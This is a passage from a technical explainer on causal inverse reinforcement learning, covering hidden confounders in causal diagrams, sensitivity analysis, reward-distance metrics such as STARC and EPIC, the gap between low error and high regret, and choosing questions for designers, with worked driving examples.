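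Someone also has to specify the irrelevant quality in advance. Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that "true" causality means "the user's belief about what is true". Like the engineer's restriction on a and c, this belief is prior knowledge and can be wrong in the same way. If an engineer declares the traffic bit Z irrelevant in the driving example, only rewards that ignore Z remain. Accelerating and holding back then look equally good on average under the true reward, and the agent has no way to find the policy that earns a reward of 1.

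*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) supplies the missing pairs by having a language model rewrite answers. Some rewrites improve or worsen one quality that matters, and others change only qualities that shouldn't matter. This assumes that the rewrites change only what they are meant to change. If a shortened answer also lost an important fact, it would teach the reward model to ignore that fact. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model and requires the reward to be insensitive to the non-causal ones.

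### When the causal diagram is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the agent can predict what its policy will do. If the diagram leaves out a hidden cause, the agent may calculate that its policy is an improvement when it actually leads to a large loss, even if the class contains the true reward and the expert wants what the designers want.

In the earlier example, the front car brakes half of the time (U = 1), and the distance is good (Y = X ⊕ U = 1) if the driver behind accelerates exactly when the front car isn't braking. This time, the driver always holds back when the tail light is on, but when it is off, the driver accelerates 80% of the time and needlessly holds back the other 20%. This driver keeps a good distance 90% of the time. The true reward is αY, and the engineer correctly states that α lies between 0.5 and 1.

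The footage doesn't show the front car's light, and the engineer leaves it out of the diagram. In the recordings, the driver accelerates 40% of the time, and the distance is good every time. When the driver holds back, it is good in five cases out of six. An agent that relies on the diagram therefore predicts that always accelerating will give a good distance 100% of the time. It calculates a worst-case gap between the driver's performance and its own of 0.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.05, which would guarantee an improvement if the diagram were correct. In reality, always accelerating gives a good distance only when the front car isn't braking, which is half of the time. The true gap is 0.4α, a loss of between 0.2 and 0.4 for α between 0.5 and 1.

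This error can mislead the agent even when the class of rewards is broad. If α can be anything from −1 to 1, the agent copies the driver, accelerates 40% of the time and calculates a gap of zero. But it accelerates at random moments, whereas the driver chose moments when the light was off. The agent therefore also keeps a good distance only half of the time and earns 0.5α, while the driver earned 0.9α. The earlier bound on the true gap doesn't apply because the wrong diagram distorts both the value of the game and the predicted frequencies.

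If the diagram had included the hidden cause, the engineer would have learned before any training that the recordings can't be used to predict the effect of accelerating, and that no policy that lacks the light as an input is sure to match the driver. An engineer can always guard against a wrong reward class by adding candidates, which means claiming less about the reward. Guarding against a wrong diagram means adding arrows for every hidden cause that can't be ruled out, and on this highway that removes the guarantee for the clone as well.

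## Testing a learned reward and its policy before use

An engineer can check the diagram, the hypothesis class and the surrogate reward for errors before the policy controls anything, then try the policy on a small scale. The engineer checks the diagram first because the later calculations rely on it.

### Independences that the diagram implies

If a set of recorded variables d-separates two others in the diagram, those two must be independent in the data, given that set. A clear dependence means the diagram is wrong. Ruan and colleagues checked their diagram this way on the highD footage. They ran a standard algorithm for inferring causal structure on the cars' speeds and accelerations, and found that the speed of the car in front was independent of the following car's earlier accelerations. This agrees with their diagram and is plausible, since drivers seldom adjust their speed to the car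 behind. But the check could not cover the arrows into the reward and the collider, which the researchers had constructed themselves.

*Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a diagram with ten variables that implies 35,787 independences. If all ten variables are recorded, testing 11 of these independences is enough, because they imply the rest. If three variables are hidden, none of those 11 tests can be run as it stands, but five different tests cover all 753 independences among the seven recorded variables. The paper's algorithm lists the necessary tests with at most polynomial time between one and the next, though the number of tests can still grow exponentially with the size of the largest confounded component.

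A wrong diagram can pass every test, since different diagrams can imply the same independences. Hidden confounding is especially hard to detect because two variables joined by an arrow may be dependent anyway, so a hidden common cause often adds nothing that a test could find. In the tail-light example, the footage contains only the traffic Z and the action X, which an arrow joins. The diagram therefore implies no testable independence, and neither does the wrong diagram that omits the light. In the front-door diagram, every pair of variables has a direct link, so there would be no independence to test even if the recordings included the reward.

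An unusual event can sometimes show that a causal diagram is wrong even though it fits the ordinary data. For example, the driver who never accelerates when the tail light ahead is on has a good distance after every recorded acceleration. One day the driver's foot slips onto the accelerator and the car gets dangerously close. If the diagram without a hidden cause were right, the distance should have stayed good.

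*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents formal tests that need only one such event. The tests rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose that, according to the diagram, a mild disturbance of a kind seen in 10% of cases caused a swerve of a kind seen in 0.001%. If the diagram is right, the chance of this is typically at most 0.001/10, or 1 in 10,000. The engineer must know where the disturbance started, or at least how many variables it could have started from. The variables must be continuous, and choosing the event because it looked strange would bias the test.

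Data from several places can also help detect hidden confounding if they include outcomes. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes a test that estimates, for each place, how people choose actions and how outcomes depend on those actions. The test assumes that these two mechanisms vary independently from place to place. If the estimates vary together, hidden confounding is a likely reason.

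### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When no test can rule out a hidden cause, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong that cause would have to be to overturn the result. One measure of strength is Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden cause can change the odds of the expert choosing one action over another in the same recorded situation. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on the expert's choice.

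In the earlier road example, accelerating is right only when the front car isn't braking, which is half of the time. This time, the driver accelerates 50% of the time when the tail light is off and 10% of the time when it is on, so the driver accelerates 30% of the time in the recordings. The distance is good in 83% of those cases and in 70% of all cases. An agent whose diagram omits the light therefore predicts that always accelerating would give a good distance 83% of the time.

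To test this prediction, we keep the 30% of cases where the driver did accelerate and assume that accelerating would have gone worse in the rest, by as much as Γ allows. The recorded odds of a good distance after accelerating are 5 to 1, so in the other cases they could be as low as 5/Γ to 1. In the worst case, always accelerating then gives a good distance with probability 0.25 + 0.7 × 5 / (5 + Γ):

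| Γ | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good distance in the worst case | 83% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The policy is guaranteed to match the driver's 70% only if Γ is at most about 2.8, a threshold that statisticians call the *design sensitivity*. We can't tell from the footage whether the real Γ is higher, but anyone who drives can say that a brake light changes the odds of accelerating by a factor of more than 2.8. In this example it changes them from 1:1 to 1:9, so Γ is 9, and the policy actually keeps a good distance only 50% of the time.

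The method fails if the expert never takes the action when it would be dangerous. For example, before the driver's foot slipped, the recordings contained no bad outcome after accelerating, so the calculation would have given 100% for every finite Γ, although the true figure was 50%.

The error from hidden influences also compounds over a series of decisions. In an example from *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020), a hidden coin determines the outcome and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 4, the expert takes action 1 two-thirds of the time if the coin shows heads, which means a good outcome, and one-third of the time if it shows tails. In records of a single decision, action 1 appears to succeed 67% of the time. In records of five decisions, always taking action 1 appears to succeed 97% of the time.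 The true success rate is 50% in both cases.

A low design sensitivity can also result from a crude calculation. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment in which a hidden cause affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. Their method could confirm that giving antibiotics was better for Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could do so only up to 1.75. In another synthetic test, *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) raised the limit from 1.4 to 2.3 with a tighter bound. None of these methods estimates how strong the hidden cause really is. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice of Γ to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors whose decisions are in the data.

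Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much information may be missing without using a causal diagram. They fit an ordinary IRL reward to the recorded data, freeze it, and then find the smallest adjustments, separate for each demonstration, that make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when the expert acted on one hidden bit and 2.7 when the expert acted on two independent hidden bits. The adjustments were largest where the hidden information mattered.

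In real intensive-care data, the ordinary reward predicted 63% of clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The adjustments averaged 5.6 when the method used all the recorded variables and 13.7 when it used only the time. However, the method assumes that the expert is nearly optimal. A driver who decides whether to accelerate by flipping a coin and one who responds to an unrecorded tail light can produce identical footage, so the method would give the same estimate of missing information for both.

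### Solving the game with other classes

Next, the engineer can check which assumption about the reward determines the policy. In the earlier example of distance and fuel, it is the assumption about w, the weight on distance. The agent always accelerates if the engineer assumes that w is at least 0.75, but copies the driver if the engineer allows any w from 0 to 1.

The engineer should also score the first policy under the wider class. At worst, when w = 0, it falls 0.1 short of the driver, whereas it beats the driver by at least 0.05 if the claim about w is true. The policy matches the driver at w = 0.5, so the designers don't have to defend the exact figure of 0.75, only be sure that distance matters more to them than fuel. The hint about the reward in the highway experiment deserves the same kind of scrutiny, since causal IRL clearly beat the drivers only when it had the hint.

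The sign of the value has to be read together with the policy:

- A positive value means that every available policy falls short of the expert under at least one candidate. The policy may still do well under the true reward, but nothing guarantees it. The engineer can look for better inputs or for candidates that the designers are willing to rule out.
- A value of zero means that the policy does at least as well as the expert under every candidate. The policy may be a copy of the expert, or one of several solutions, some of them better under the true reward.
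- A negative value means an improvement under every candidate. If widening the class slightly brings the value back to zero, the improvement depends on whatever the narrower class excluded.

All three readings assume that the diagram is right.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because rescaling and potential shaping can change every number without changing which policy is best. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore such differences. One version works like this:

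1. Choose any fixed policy and calculate what each state is worth under it, separately for each reward.
2. For every action, take the reward, subtract the worth of the current state, and add the discounted worth of the next state. This cancels out any shaping.
3. Divide each set of results by the square root of the sum of its squares, which removes the scale.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between the two sets. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 2 if they rank them in opposite order.

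We can apply this to the earlier environment with states A and B, where being in B gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9. The fixed policy is "always stay". Under the true reward, A has value 0 and B has value 10. Under the shaped reward, their values are 0 and −10. For switching in A, step 2 gives 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 18 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one. The "swapped" rows repeat the calculation for the environment where the effects of the two actions in A are swapped.

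| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 18 | −1 | −19 |
| True, after step 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Shaped, after step 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| True, after step 2, swapped | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shaped, after step 2, swapped | 0 | 18.9 | 0 | −17.1 |

The distance is 0 in the original environment and 1.45 in the swapped one, slightly more than the distance of 1.41 between two unrelated rewards. An engineer who knows how the new environment works can therefore detect the problem without training a policy in it.

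Skalse and colleagues bound the true reward lost by choosing one policy over another when the surrogate ranks it at least as high. As a share of the range between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the distance between the surrogate and the true reward, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means that when the distance is large, some such choice loses a lot.

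*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the older EPIC distance, which doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. EPIC removes shaping from both rewards by averaging over randomly drawn states and actions, then calculates the correlation ρ between the results over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

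In our example, the distance depends on which transitions we include. It is 0 if we include only the four that can occur in the original environment. It is 0.92 if we include all eight combinations of state, action and next state, because the two rewards differ greatly on transitions that are impossible now but could become possible later. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage for this reason. However, their bound on the loss is loose. With all eight transitions, it multiplies the distance by 1,280 and by the size of the reward, so only a tiny distance guarantees a small loss.

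Skalse and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The loss in true reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the EPIC distance and 0.86 with the corresponding STARC distance. In larger environments, both distances have to be estimated from samples, and the errors can be large. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

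The main obstacle is that both distances require the true reward, which the engineer doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. But methods that use the same confounded recordings can make the same mistake. The engineer can also measure how far the surrogate is from each of the other candidates in the class. If a candidate is far away and the designers can't rule it out, the engineer has good reason to ask them more questions.

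### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can pass a test on held-out data and still produce a bad policy, as happened with the simulated robots in the previous section. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low error on the training data does not ensure low *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy.

Suppose a driver has three options:

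| | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fall far behind | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tailgate | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The learned reward is right in 99.9% of cases, so its average error is only 0.001. But the best policy under this reward always tailgates and earns 0 instead of 0.8, the largest possible loss.

The example also shows when a low error is enough to guarantee low regret. If every option makes up at least a fraction d of the data and the average error is ε, the errors on any two options add up to at most ε/d, and the regret can't exceed that sum. Here, d is 0.001, so the engineer would need an average error of 0.0001 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. A low enough error is therefore safe for any given data that include every option, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest option is, so no single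 level is safe for all data. With many states and actions, d is usually far too small for the guarantee to be useful.

Complete coverage doesn't help if the learning method is based on a wrong interpretation of the data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states. State 1 gives no reward, and each attempt to move from it to state 2 succeeds with a small probability ε. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can move to state 3, which gives a reward of M and leads back to state 1. With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy keeps moving through the states and averages a reward of 0.75 per step.

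Suppose people compare states by future as well as immediate reward. They rate state 2 highly because it is one step from the payoff. A method that treats these judgements as immediate rewards gives state 2 a high reward, so the agent stays there and earns −1 per step. The paper proves that this happens even if the learned reward fits the comparisons as well as possible and the comparisons connect all the states.

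A better test judges the reward by the policy it produces, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) does in its analysis. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem during training. As a language model's answers move away from the ones people judged, the method retrains the reward model, giving more weight to judged answers that the language model is currently likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't supply judgements about behaviour absent from the data.

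### Trials under intervention

A trial run measures what the policy does when it is in control, so hidden confounding in the recordings can't distort the result. Somebody has to score the runs because the reward is unknown, but a few runs may be enough to expose a large error. The agent with the wrong diagram in the previous section keeps a good distance only half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent trials is 1 in 1,024. Rare failures take many more runs to find. After 300 runs without a crash, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below about 1%.

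Gleave and colleagues point out that a policy may do badly in trials because its training failed, even though the reward was right, and that it may do well under a wrong reward. Suppose the designers want a robot to go to the kitchen or, if it can't, to the hall, but not to the stairs. An agent that has learned to prefer the stairs to the hall will still go to the kitchen in every trial, but if somebody later locks the kitchen, it will go to the stairs. Trials should therefore include conditions that differ from those of the demonstrations, such as the changed wind that exposed the compass-based robots in the maze.

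### Questions that separate the remaining candidates

The designers could have settled the robot's case by answering one question about whether they prefer the hall or the stairs. The most useful questions are about situations where the remaining candidate rewards disagree and the disagreement would change the policy.

In the example of distance and fuel, suppose the engineer asks the designers whether accelerating to a good distance is better than holding back at a poor one. The first option has a reward of w and the second 1 − w, so the answer shows whether w is above 0.5, the point where always accelerating breaks even. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a reliable answer provides one bit of information, and one with a 10% chance of being wrong provides about half a bit. Asking whether a good distance without accelerating is better than a poor distance with it would reveal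 nothing, because no candidate reward scores the second option higher.

In an early method by Lopes and colleagues, the agent asks the expert what to do in the states where the expert's choice is hardest to predict. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this wastes questions. If two lanes are equally good, the expert's choice stays unpredictable however often the agent asks, and the answers reveal nothing new about the reward. The paper instead selects states where a demonstration would give the agent more information about the reward.

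*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also works this way. In its example, the agent knows how to move around a grid but not how bad mud, water and lava are. It calculates how much it expects a demonstration from each possible starting square to reduce its uncertainty, then requests one from the square with the largest expected reduction. Villin and colleagues use the same idea to choose a whole environment.

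*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) discusses how to choose between kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations by a flawless expert in one environment and by a noisy expert in another. It recommends the kind that will be most informative whatever the data turn out to be.

Questions to the designers are more useful than further demonstrations in one respect, because the answers reflect what the designers want rather than what the expert wanted. But questions chosen this way can only separate candidates already in the class. If every candidate ignores spilled food, they will all give it the same score, and no question will be about it. Showing the designers video of the trial runs and asking what they would object to gives them a chance to name something the engineer left out.
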